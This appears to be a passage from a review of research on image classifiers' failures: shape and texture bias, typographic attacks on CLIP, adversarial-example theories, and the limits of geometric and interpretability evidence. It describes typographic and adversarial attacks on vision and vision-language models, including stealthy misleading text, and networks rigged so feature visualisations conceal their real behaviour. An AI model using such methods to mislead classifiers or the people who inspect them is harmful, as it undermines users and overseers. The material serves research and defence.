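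Burgert and colleagues conclude that older convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, and that better training reduces this dependence. But the comparison between columns is uneven. By the team's measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling small tiles left only 18% of the shape, so a larger drop in the second column is partly due to a stronger intervention. Comparisons within a column are safer, and in those the newer networks come much closer to people.

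The second column doesn't refute the idea that ordinary networks classify by small patches, because shuffling damages almost every 33-pixel patch and adds artificial edges. The small tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so a patch of that size fits inside one tile at only about 2% of positions. The table also leaves out the strongest models of 2026, since its newest design, ConvNeXtV2, dates from 2023.

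The kind of pattern that matters depends on the classes. In the same study, networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, while those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Texture is useful for classifying land use because fields and residential areas often differ in their surface patterns rather than in any single outline.

### Written words

In the table, CLIP comes closest to people, but it can fail when an image contains writing. Goh and colleagues found features in its last layers that respond to a subject in several forms. One responds to spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*, describes another that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Writing dollar signs on a photograph of a dog activates this feature, and the classifier labels the dog a piggy bank.

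*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that writing "pizza" eight times across a picture of a chihuahua raised the probability of "pizza" to 83.7% and lowered that of "chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5%. The researchers then tested other words on 1,000 ImageNet photographs each, using a readout trained on CLIP's features. Adding "trash" caused 95.4% of the photographs to be classified as waste containers. With "shark", 62.2% were classified as great white sharks, with "meow", 46.5% as Siamese cats, and with "$$$", 36.4% as piggy banks. The writing changed only 7% to 8% of the pixels. The researchers had searched for words that worked well, so an arbitrary word would probably succeed less often.

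The dog is still plainly visible in these pictures, but the word adds so much evidence for its own class that it outweighs the evidence for the dog. A word on a sign or package often helps match an image with its caption, so responding to writing is useful except when the writing and the object disagree.

Later models have the same weakness. *SCAM* (2025) provides photographs of real objects with handwritten words beside them, the same scenes without the words, and versions with digitally added text. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the 99 vision-language models tested on SCAM fell by 26% on average when misleading words were present. It also describes a program that uses a language model to choose misleading text that suits the scene, so people are less likely to find it odd.

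*Not What You Asked For* traces the effect to a few attention heads in the later layers of CLIP's image network. Attention heads pass information between positions in a transformer, and these ones copy information about writing into the summary that CLIP compares with captions. *Dyslexify* (2025) suppresses such components without retraining. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that, with a similar intervention, several large chat models that use CLIP to process images answered questions more accurately when the pictures contained distracting words. The intervention's success is good evidence that the writing affects the answer through these components.

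### Small changes that add up

A weighted sum can also change a lot without any single strong pattern. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, uses this to explain adversarial examples.

Take a score that is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values of an image, scaled from 0 to 1, where every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. Now change each value by 0.01, about 2.6 grey levels, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change adds 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 to the score, and together they add

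150,528 × 0.0002 ≈ 30.

If the signs of the changes are random instead, most contributions cancel out. The typical shift is then

√150,528 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.08.

The aligned and random changes are equally large at every pixel, but the aligned change has almost 400 times the effect. If one class leads another by 10 points, the aligned change can put it 20 points behind, while the random change makes almost no difference. The effect of the aligned change grows with the number of inputs. With the same weights, the shift would be only 0.6 points for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values.

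A ReLU network is linear within each flat-sided piece of input space, so Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss once and moved every pixel value by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. This single step often changed the label the network gave the image.

The effect of having many inputs also depends on how much scores differ between ordinary photographs. Suppose all the weights are +0.02, so the score measures brightness. Making an image brighter by 0.01 shifts the score by 30, but the scores of two photographs whose average brightness differs by 0.1 are about 300 points apart, so a shift of 30 would seldom change the label. If the weights instead alternate between positive and negative like the squares of a chessboard, the contributions of neighbouring pixels in a photograph nearly cancel out. Scores then differ much less between photographs,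 and a shift of 30 matters a great deal. The classifier is fragile in the second case because it responds strongly to a pattern that hardly varies in real images.

Linearity also leaves some observations unexplained. If a network were linear over the whole distance to another class, a single step would work as well as many small ones. But attacks that recompute the gradient after every step usually succeed more often than single-step attacks, so the slopes must change along the way. Adversarially trained ReLU networks also consist of linear pieces, yet their boundaries lie several times farther from typical images than those of normally trained networks. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) accept that linearity makes gradient attacks possible but argue that we still need to explain which directions are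 sensitive and why.

### Predictive patterns that people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) proposes that photographs contain faint patterns that help to predict the class, although people don't notice or use them. Training a network only for accuracy does not penalize it for using these patterns.

Let the label y be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and let f(x) measure how strongly a pattern is present in image x. The paper calls the pattern useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if the average stays positive even after someone makes the worst permitted small change to each image. For example, a faint pattern might measure +0.1 in every dog picture and −0.1 in every cat picture. A classifier that relies on it makes no mistakes on unaltered pictures. But if a permitted change can shift the measurement by 0.2, the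 pattern is useful without being robustly useful, and the paper calls it a "non-robust feature".

The main experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain such patterns:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, pick a class at random and change the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class. A picture of a dog might become a "cat" that still looks like a dog.
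3. Replace the original label with the new one.
4. Train a second network from scratch on these images and labels only.
5. Test the second network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

To a person, the second network's training images look randomly labelled. Yet the network classified ordinary test images far more accurately than chance. The visible animals and vehicles had no systematic connection with the labels, so the network must have learned to do this mainly from the small changes.

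In a second version, the new class was always the next one in the list, so every dog was labeled "frog". A network that relied on the visible dog would mislabel ordinary dogs as frogs. Accuracy was lower in this version but still well above chance.

In a published discussion of the paper, Gabriel Goh objected that the small changes might also slightly strengthen robust patterns, which a network could learn from in the version with random classes. This objection applies less to the second version, because the visible patterns there consistently point to the wrong class.

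Preetum Nakkiran raised a broader objection in the same discussion. He constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others, and found that a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about ordinary images. At least some adversarial examples therefore exploit peculiarities of a single network rather than generally useful patterns.

The experiment also doesn't identify the patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that the small changes may activate mixtures of ordinary, useful patterns that overlap inside the network. Stevinson and colleagues argue that robustness may depend on how a network represents a pattern, rather than on the pattern itself, so the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another.

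### More concepts than dimensions

Both papers build on the idea that a layer can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Each concept, such as fur or a wheel, corresponds to a direction in the layer's feature space. (Both papers call these concepts features, but here a feature is one of the numbers that a layer computes.) A space with d dimensions can have at most d directions at right angles to one another, so if a layer represents more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap.

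The readout of a ResNet-18 for ImageNet maps 512 features to 1,000 classes, so the weight vectors for different classes cannot all be at right angles to each other. The evenly spread arrangement of neural collapse does not fit either, because it needs 999 dimensions.

If each concept i is present with strength a_i along a direction v_i of length 1, the reading for concept j is

v_j · h = a_j + sum over i ≠ j of a_i (v_j · v_i).

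The first term is the strength of the concept itself. The rest is interference from other concepts.

Five concepts can share two dimensions if their directions are 72 degrees apart. Each direction then has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. If concept 1 is absent but both of its neighbours are present with strength 1, the reading for concept 1 is 0.62. A network can remove the interference from one neighbour alone by subtracting, say, 0.4 from the reading and setting negative results to zero, but with both neighbours present, 0.22 remains. If the two neighbours rarely occur together in the training images, such errors hardly affect the training loss.

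In a larger space, many small overlaps can add up. If 400 concepts each overlap with a target by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the reading for the target by 1. Goodfellow's argument has the same form, with pixels instead of concepts. An unfamiliar image might also enter a class region this way, by combining concepts that never occur together in photographs. Neither paper tested this, since both studied small, deliberate changes to familiar inputs.

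### Tests in toy models

Gorton and Lewis used a small network that compresses 100 artificial concepts into 20 numbers and tries to recover them. They controlled how often each concept was present. When concepts are rare, they seldom interfere with each other, so training packs more of them into the same 20 numbers, which is called superposition. Across 30 such networks, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to small changes designed to spoil the recovery.

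They also tested the opposite direction by training networks adversarially, which made them more robust and reduced superposition. In one comparison, the average overlap between concepts was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. But the amount of superposition did not fully determine vulnerability. Networks that stored concepts in opposite pairs were less vulnerable than expected from the general trend, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition.

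Stevinson and colleagues used a toy task in which every input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. They could therefore calculate the correct answer again after any change. Their network squeezes the inputs into m numbers, h = W_e x, and computes the logits of k classes from these. The most effective small change δ for moving an input from class j to class i is proportional to

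W_eᵀ (w_i − w_j),

where w_i and w_j are the readout weights of the two classes. Adversarial changes found by a gradient method pointed almost exactly this way, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This agreement is weak evidence for superposition, because in a linear network the formula is simply the gradient of the difference between two logits.

When the team gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Adding classes without adding dimensions made the network steadily less robust.

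The team also tested whether adversarial examples transferred between networks with different starting weights. When the input numbers varied independently, the networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of the examples transferred. Linking the inputs of pairs of classes raised this to 33%. When the links between inputs fixed the order of all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical, and 98% transferred. In this toy task, overlap is enough to create adversarial examples, which transfer between networks that share the same pattern of overlap.

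### Tests in image classifiers

The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts an image classifier represents. Gorton and Lewis applied sparse autoencoders to ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with different strengths of adversarial training. Sparse autoencoders are additional networks that rebuild a layer's features from a small number of learned directions, which should be harder when overlap is heavy. With the same number of directions in use, the autoencoders rebuilt the features of the more robust networks more accurately.

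Gorton and Lewis say they have no other hypothesis for this result, but another is possible. Adversarial training may make features vary in fewer ways, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not concepts overlap.

They also counted how many learned directions were active. In the last group of layers, ordinary images activated about 126 directions, adversarial examples made in a single step activated 128, and those made in many steps activated about 351. The large increase would be expected if a strong attack raises many overlapping concepts at once. It could also arise because the autoencoder learned from ordinary images and needs more directions to describe unusual features. The researchers could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the network more robust.

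Stevinson and colleagues controlled overlap in vision transformers by inserting a narrow layer of m numbers before the readout. For each successful adversarial example, they measured how strongly the change to the image pushed towards each class. They correlated these measurements with a prediction based only on the readout weights, leaving out the original and target classes because the attack determines those two. A correlation of 1 would mean that the readout weights completely predicted the side effects on the other classes.

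On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer before the readout had two numbers and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 numbers to 0.34 with 100. The two-number layer also reduced the transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 58.7%, but the team reports that the overlap followed the same trend in ResNet-50 networks that kept more of their accuracy. A high correlation is partly unavoidable in a narrow layer, because if all ten logits depend on two numbers, any change that raises one logit must also move most of the others. The result therefore explains the side effects of an attack better than why such a small change succeeds.

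The researchers also trained transformers without a narrow layer, using increasingly strong penalties on large weights. As the penalty increased, the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the features fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So interference can shape attacks even on a network that nobody deliberately narrowed, but with the weakest penalty, the overlap between classes predicted very little of the side effects. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

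## Why are geometric explanations hard to verify?

In the narrow-layer experiments, the overlap between classes predicted the side effects of attacks, but a narrow layer makes some of that correlation unavoidable. Many tests of geometric explanations have a similar weakness, because they would give much the same result even if the explanation were wrong. Distances can depend on arbitrary units, pictures omit most directions, searches cover almost none of the space, and some tools can find only the kind of structure they assume.

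### Distances that depend on units

If a ReLU unit computes one feature, multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 4 makes the feature four times as large for every image, because ReLU(4a) = 4 × ReLU(a). Dividing the unit's outgoing weights by 4 then keeps every logit the same as before, so the network still gives every possible image the same label with the same confidence.

The feature space has changed, however. Suppose three images have the features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The second image is the first one's nearest neighbour, at a distance of 1, while the third is at a distance of 2. Multiplying the first feature by 4 changes these distances to 4 and 2, so the third image becomes the nearest. It also changes the angle between (1, 1) and (1, 0) from 45 degrees to 14.

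Each feature can have its own scaling factor, so one classifier has infinitely many possible feature spaces. Some geometric properties are the same in all of them, such as whether a flat boundary can separate two groups of images. Mahalanobis distance also stays the same, because it measures distance relative to the features' spread, which scales with the features. It does change if engineers add a constant to the variances. Nearest-neighbour distances, cosine similarities and the effective rank of the features depend on the scaling.

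One reply is that training favours some scalings over others. A common penalty adds up the squares of all the weights. If a unit's incoming and outgoing weights each have a length of 1, they add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Multiplying one length by 4 and dividing the other by 4 raises this to 16 + 1/16, or about 16.06. Because the penalty favours balanced lengths, distances in networks trained with the same recipe may well be comparable. If the networks were trained with different penalties, though, a difference in feature distances may reflect little more than scaling.

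Class regions in input space don't have this problem, because rescaling a feature doesn't change any image's label. But an image's distance from the edge of its region still depends on how we measure distance. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1) gives a Euclidean distance of 0.55. Changing a single value by 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5, so the second image is closer to the original. If distance means the largest change to any value, as in many studies of adversarial examples, the first image is 50 times closer.

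### What pictures leave out

A flat slice through input space shows distances correctly, but only in the two directions it contains. To see what this can hide, suppose that an image consists of just two numbers, x and z, and that every real photograph has z = 0. Cats and dogs alternate along this line, with cats at x = 0, 2, 4 and dogs at x = 1, 3, 5. A network computes

f = cos(πx) + 10z

and answers "cat" when f is positive. It labels all the photographs correctly. A picture of the line z = 0 shows each boundary halfway between a cat and a dog, at a comfortable distance of 0.5 from both. But lowering z by slightly more than 0.1 turns the cat at x = 0 into a "dog". The picture is accurate, yet it leaves out the direction in which the boundary is closest.

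In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) placed points of two classes in a chessboard pattern on a flat sheet halfway up a cube, then trained a small network to separate them. The network's boundary was a gently wavy surface that stayed close to the whole sheet, passing just below one class and just above the other. Someone who saw only a drawing of the sheet would expect vertical walls between the squares.

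The choice of slice also affects how the geometry looks. Paiton and colleagues illustrate their measurements with slices through real class regions. They chose planes where the boundary was unusually far away in directions between the ones they measured, so the slices show how much the distance can vary but not what a typical slice looks like.

Projections compress all the dimensions into one picture. Paiton and colleagues point out that this can put different points in the same place and distort the distances between them, and that there is no way to get from a spot in the picture back to an image. Some arrangements cannot be projected without distortion. In a fully collapsed network with ten classes, all ten class means are equally far apart, but at most three points on a flat page can be. Any flat map of that network must therefore show some classes as closer together than others.

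The t-SNE method arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours in the original space tend to stay close. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) tested it on artificial data in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*. Two clusters came out about the same size, although one was ten times as spread out as the other in the original data. At one setting, 500 points of random noise in 100 dimensions seemed to form distinct clusters. So when unfamiliar images form their own cluster on a t-SNE map, it is worth measuring distances in feature space to check whether the images are separate there too.

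### Failed searches

In three dimensions, a cone that extends 60 degrees from its axis contains a quarter of all directions, but in 3,072 dimensions, a cone of the same width contains less than 10⁻¹⁹⁰ of them. A random search would have practically no chance of finding such a cone, even with many computers.

Testing random images has the same limitation. If none of 10,000 random images has some property, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of all images have it. But 0.03% of all possible CIFAR-10 images is still a number with more than 7,390 digits.

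Searches that follow gradients do far better, but they can stop too early or get stuck. Evolutionary searches can also stop too early, as the first attempts to fool AlexNet with static did. A successful search proves that an image exists, but a search may fail because of its method rather than because no such image exists.

Measurements of the distance to a boundary have the same weakness. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) notes that finding the nearest misclassified point is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast enough to guarantee the answer for every large network. Paiton and colleagues therefore describe their distances as upper bounds, meaning that the boundary may be closer than their program found but not farther away.

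They located the boundary along random directions between their main ones by repeatedly halving an interval. Suppose a line crosses the boundary at distances of 1, 2 and 5, and the search starts with the interval from 0 to 8. At the midpoint, 4, the image has its original label again, so the program discards the first half of the interval and eventually returns 5. This is a real crossing, but the search has missed the one at 1, which is five times closer. Nobody knows how often this happens in real networks, though narrow extensions of other classes' regions would make it more likely.

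### Tools that find what they assume

Feature visualisation is a widely used method for finding out what a unit in a network responds to. It works much like the gradient method for fooling images, but maximises that unit's output. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that the resulting images can be unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs.

They built a circuit from six ReLU units and inserted it into Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet. Let F be the output of the unit for "feather" and D that of the unit for "donut". An added classifier outputs E = 1 for a photograph and E = 0 for a picture made by feature visualisation. With a large constant k, the circuit computes

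A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)).

If k = 100 and a photograph has F = 8 and D = 1, the first term is ReLU(1 − 100) = 0 and the second is 8, so A equals F. During feature visualisation, the second term is zero and A equals D. The new unit therefore responds to photographs of feathers, but its visualisation shows a donut.

The team used this trick on every unit in the last layer, and could make the visualisations show the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the added classifier was right 99.5% of the time. In a ResNet-50, a different trick made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer look nearly identical without changing the accuracy. It added units that stayed inactive for photographs but became active at the much higher outputs that feature visualisation produces.

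These networks were rigged, so the researchers also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. If a visualisation of "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. The researchers scored the similarity between these activations on a scale where 0 is typical for photographs of two different classes and 1 for photographs of the same class. Visualisations scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third. This evidence comes from one old network and one visualisation method, but it is a reason for caution about any account of class regions that relies on optimised images, because those images may reach a region through patterns of activation that photographs never produce.

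The paper also proves that the most strongly activating image says little about the rest of a function. Consider two functions of two pixels with values from 0 to 1:

f₁ = 0.5x + 0.5y and f₂ = 0.9x + 0.1y.

Both f₁ and f₂ have a maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so feature visualisation would give identical results for them. At (1, 0), however, f₁ is 0.5 and f₂ is 0.9. Geirhos and colleagues show that for neural networks in general, no method of interpreting such results can guarantee a better prediction of a function's value than always guessing the midpoint between its highest and lowest values. A visualisation may still be informative about a particular network, because the theorem only rules out a guarantee. They recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them.

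Sparse autoencoders make a different kind of assumption. In *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues argue that each type can find only concepts arranged in a certain way. A common type uses units of the form ReLU(w · h + b), each active on one side of a flat surface. If a network represents small, medium and large objects by the values 1, 2 and 3 along one direction, a unit that is active at 2 is also active at 1 or 3, so no single unit can respond only to medium objects. The autoencoder may still reconstruct the features perfectly by combining several units, so accurate reconstruction doesn't show that it has found the network's concepts.

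Hindupur and colleagues designed a type of autoencoder that allows for curved boundaries and for concepts that vary in different numbers of directions, and it recovered concepts that other types had missed. This complicates Gorton and Lewis's evidence for superposition in ResNet-18 networks, which they based on how well autoencoders could rebuild the features. Concepts can be hard to rebuild because they overlap heavily or because their arrangement doesn't suit the autoencoder.

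### The dimpled-manifold model

Real photographs vary in far fewer ways than arbitrary images do, so researchers often treat them as lying on or near a curved surface of relatively few dimensions, called the image manifold. Shamir and colleagues proposed the dimpled-manifold model to explain adversarial examples. According to this model, training first moves the decision boundary close to the image manifold, then forms shallow dimples in the boundary so that each training image ends up on the correct side.

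The toy function cos(πx) + 10z behaves this way. Its boundary, z = −cos(πx)/10, stays within 0.1 of the line of photographs, dipping below each cat and rising above each dog. An adversarial change moves a photograph slightly off the line rather than towards a photograph of the other class. The factor of 10 makes the function steep in the z direction, which keeps the dimples in the boundary shallow. Shamir and colleagues argue that networks develop such steep slopes away from the manifold because shallow dimples are easier to form.

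The model also gives a different explanation for the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network learned to recognise ordinary images from altered images with apparently wrong labels. Suppose that all photographs lie at height 0 and that the first network's boundary runs at −1 beneath the cats and at +1 above the dogs. The attack lowers the cats to −2 and labels them "dog", and raises the dogs to +2 and labels them "cat". A second network trained on these images could learn the same boundary, with "cat" above it. An ordinary cat at height 0 is above that boundary, so the second network classifies it correctly. This explanation does not require faint patterns that predict the class, although Shamir and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary.

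To test the model on real images, they approximated the manifold with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the image from that list. They then measured how much of each adversarial change lay along the manifold. In an n-dimensional space, a random change is typically about √(n/k) times as long as its part along a k-dimensional manifold. The table compares this ratio with the one measured for adversarial changes. The last column shows how much larger a change had to be when the attack could move only along the manifold.

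| Images | Ratio for a random change | Ratio for adversarial changes | Size of change needed along the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times |

Adversarial changes lie mostly off the manifold, but so do random ones, because most directions lead off it. The adversarial changes were further off the manifold than expected by chance only on CIFAR-10. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST may be an exception because a linear classifier works well on it, but this doesn't explain the ImageNet result.

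The last column adds little independent evidence. If the score is roughly linear near the image and the attack follows its gradient, the two measured columns should be equal, and they nearly are. The team also reports that the part of the change along the manifold produced 8%, 4% and 2% of the effect on the logits. Under the same assumptions, that share should equal 1 divided by the square of the measured ratio, or about 7%, 3% and 3%, so all three results amount to one measurement.

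The autoencoders also approximate the manifold too coarsely to show where it lies at the scale of an adversarial change, even if they get its main directions right. By the paper's figures, the average distance between a CIFAR-10 image and its rebuilt version was 7.88, while the adversarial examples were only about 0.3 away from their images. The paper also reports a much smaller error for the autoencoder, but even that would imply a distance of about 0.55.

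Different approximations of the manifold can lead to opposite conclusions. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks along an approximate manifold succeeded more often than attacks off it. *Adversarial Spheres* avoids the problem by using artificial points on two spheres, so the manifold is known exactly. Its attack took up to 1,000 small steps to raise the loss, returning the point to its sphere after each one so that the true class never changed. The attack still found errors, so adversarial examples don't have to leave the manifold. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024) attributes part of the vulnerability to classes that are hard to separate on the manifold.

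It is also unclear why the slopes off the manifold should be steep. Training changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input value it multiplies. If z is 0 in every training image, training never adjusts the weights on z, except that a penalty may shrink them. Any steep slope along z must then be left over from the random starting weights. In the chessboard experiment, the sheet was at z = 0.5, so training did adjust these weights. Whether a network can learn a steep slope may therefore depend on the choice of origin.

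The model's explanation of why adversarial changes look like noise also has a problem. Shamir and colleagues argue that a direction at right angles to the manifold should resemble noise. In an appendix, however, they attribute the noisy look to attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel value, which typically change every value by about the same amount. When they limited the ordinary (Euclidean) distance instead, the changes followed the outline of the object.

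In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly at first and then levelled off, which fits the account of training in Shamir and colleagues' model. But the distance was already small at the start, and some decrease would be expected under any account in which the boundary ends up close to the images. Shamir and colleagues say that their model doesn't yet explain why adversarial examples often work on several networks. In *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, Bell (2024) developed mathematical tools particularly with this model in mind, but left testing his own conjecture to later research.

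### Comparing five explanations

The dimpled-manifold model is one of five explanations for why images get surprising labels. For each explanation, the table lists one prediction it shares with others and one that could distinguish it from them.

| Explanation | Shared prediction | More specific prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large regions | Networks confidently label some unrecognisable images (also linear accumulation and superposition) | Slices in a few dozen random directions reach every class | Confirmed on CIFAR-10, though perhaps partly outside the valid colour range |
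| Linear accumulation | Small deliberate changes do far more than random ones (also the three below) | One large step works as well as many small ones | Usually false |
| Non-robust features | Adversarial examples carry over between networks (also superposition, if the networks arrange concepts alike) | Networks can learn ordinary classes from adversarial changes alone | Confirmed, but the dimpled-manifold model also explains it |
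| Superposition | Attacks on one class affect others (also any account in which the logits share features) | Less overlap makes a network more robust | Supported in toy models, untested by direct intervention in image classifiers |
| Dimpled manifold | The boundary is close to ordinary images (also linear accumulation and non-robust features) | Adversarial changes avoid the manifold more than random ones do | True for one of three image collections |

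The second column shows why so many experiments seem to support whichever explanation their authors prefer. Showing again that a small change can alter a label does not strengthen the case for any one of the last four explanations. More than one explanation can also be true at once. For example, a faint but useful pattern could overlap with other concepts inside the network, and its effect on the logits could build up through many small pixel changes.

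Adversarial training seems to be a better way to test the non-robust features account against the dimpled-manifold model. If the non-robust features account is right, this training makes a network rely on different patterns. According to Shamir and colleagues, it mainly deepens the dimples and leaves the overall course of the boundary much the same. Feather and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks have more recognisable metamers, which seems to favour the non-robust features account. But the dimpled-manifold model also predicts that gradients will point more along the manifold once the dimples are deep, which could make optimised images look more natural. To decide between the two, researchers would have to agree in advance on how much the boundary can move before it counts as a different boundary.

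### Markers of failure

Two studies from 2026 leave mechanisms aside and ask whether the geometry of familiar images' features can warn of failures elsewhere.

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10 with many different settings, and all of them classified 88% to 95% of test images correctly. They then froze each network's features and trained a new readout on classes the network had never seen, such as those of CIFAR-100. The readout's accuracy measures how useful the features are for new classes, but not what the original classifier does with an image that belongs to none of its own classes.

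The team compares its markers to blood pressure or cholesterol, which can signal a risk before anyone understands the cause. The markers come from a formula for how easily classes can be told apart. For P classes, the smallest number of random directions in which a flat boundary can still separate them at least half of the time is

N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)).

Here D is the effective dimension of the classes, giving more weight to the points that matter most for separating them, and R is the spread within a class relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. The utility, Ψ, runs from 0 to 1 and is low when a class has been compressed more than separation requires. With P = 2, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N is about 11. If D falls to 8, N falls to about 9, which means the familiar classes are easier to separate. But networks with a low D, like those with a low Ψ, tended to do worse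 on new classes. Chou and colleagues suggest that these networks rely on too few features, for example using grass to recognise cows.

They then applied this finding to a different set of networks, which makes it a real prediction. PyTorch offers an older and a newer set of weights for many ImageNet classifiers, and the newer ones are always more accurate on ImageNet. In the paper's table of results, D and Ψ together favored one set of weights for 14 designs, the older set for 13 and the newer set for one. Across nine collections of new classes, these choices were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time, although that figure appears to cover all 20 designs the team examined.

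Always choosing the older weights would have given the right answer in 85 of the same 126 comparisons (67%), almost as many as using the markers. The markers' entire advantage comes from one design, a WideResNet. Eight of the 14 designs belong to a single family, RegNet, so the comparisons are far from independent. The newer training recipe may both reduce D and make features less useful for new classes, without the lower D being the cause.

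Chou and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the markers. Untrained networks have a high effective dimension but generalise poorly, so the rule applies only among networks that already do well on familiar images. When the shifted images were noisy or blurred versions of familiar classes, test accuracy was a better predictor than geometry.

Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, found a link between the geometry of a network's features and its accuracy on shifted images of familiar classes. They compared copies of a network saved at different points during training. Within each class, they connected images that were among each other's nearest neighbours in feature space. They then computed the overall complexity and curvature of the resulting web of connections. Curvature is high when neighbouring images share many neighbours.

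Saved copies with lower complexity had higher accuracy on shifted images, with a rank correlation of −0.88. For curvature, the correlation with accuracy was +0.68. Two much simpler measures correlated more strongly with accuracy than either of these did, namely the length of the features (−0.91) and how unevenly the features spread over directions (+0.93). The paper nevertheless concludes that its measures capture structure that length-based measures miss.

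Training time could explain much of this. During training, accuracy on shifted images usually rises, and many properties of the features also drift steadily in one direction. Any two quantities that drift steadily will have a rank correlation near 1 or −1, whether or not one affects the other. In the main test, the last copy saved did best on shifted images, with an accuracy of 89.75%. The complexity measure selected this copy, but so would always choosing the last one. Curvature alone selected a copy from epoch 60, which had an accuracy of 71.25%.

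Hazratian and Zia also shuffled the labels, shuffled the features and rewired the connections at random. These changes made the correlations vanish or reverse, while rotating the feature space left them largely intact. The controls show that the measures depend on which images are neighbours, not just on how many connections there are. They don't rule out training time as an explanation for the correlations, because shuffling would also destroy a steady drift. Hazratian and Zia describe their analysis as diagnostic rather than causal.

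Rescaling a single feature can change which images are neighbours, as well as the curvature and the effective dimension, without affecting accuracy. To find out whether geometry affects accuracy, researchers have to change the geometry through training while holding other things constant.

### What a good test needs

A prediction is most useful if researchers state it before the measurement and if rival explanations predict something else. For example, the dimpled-manifold model's prediction that adversarial changes lie mostly off the manifold was almost certain to come true, because random changes do too. A more useful prediction is that adversarial changes lie off the manifold more than random changes do, and it failed on two of the three image collections.

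An intervention changes the supposed cause and as little else as possible. Stevinson and colleagues increased the overlap between classes by narrowing a layer, but the narrowest layer also made the network much less accurate. Any change in robustness could then come from the overlap or from the damage to the network. Comparing networks of equal accuracy, as Chou and colleagues did on CIFAR-10, removes one such difference, but it isn't a substitute for changing the geometry itself.

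Controls with a known answer test whether a method works. The loop-filling program had to detect an artificial hole, and Paiton and colleagues checked their curvature formula on simple surfaces. Controls can also change how a result is interpreted. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measured the dimension of the set of images that CLIP matches to a caption, such as "a photo of a bedroom". One common estimate, the participation ratio, gave more than 135,000 of a possible 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. The researchers repeated the measurement with a caption of random letters and found no detectable difference, so the huge dimension is not evidence that CLIP has learned an overly broad concept of bedrooms.

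The size of the gap also depends on the estimation method. A second method, based on each image's two nearest neighbours, gave at least 3,450 dimensions for CLIP's images and about 45 for photographs. That is a ratio of about 77, compared with nearly 7,000 under the first method. CLIP's sets are much larger by both methods, but neither method can support a theory that depends on a particular number without a test on sets of known dimension and similar size.

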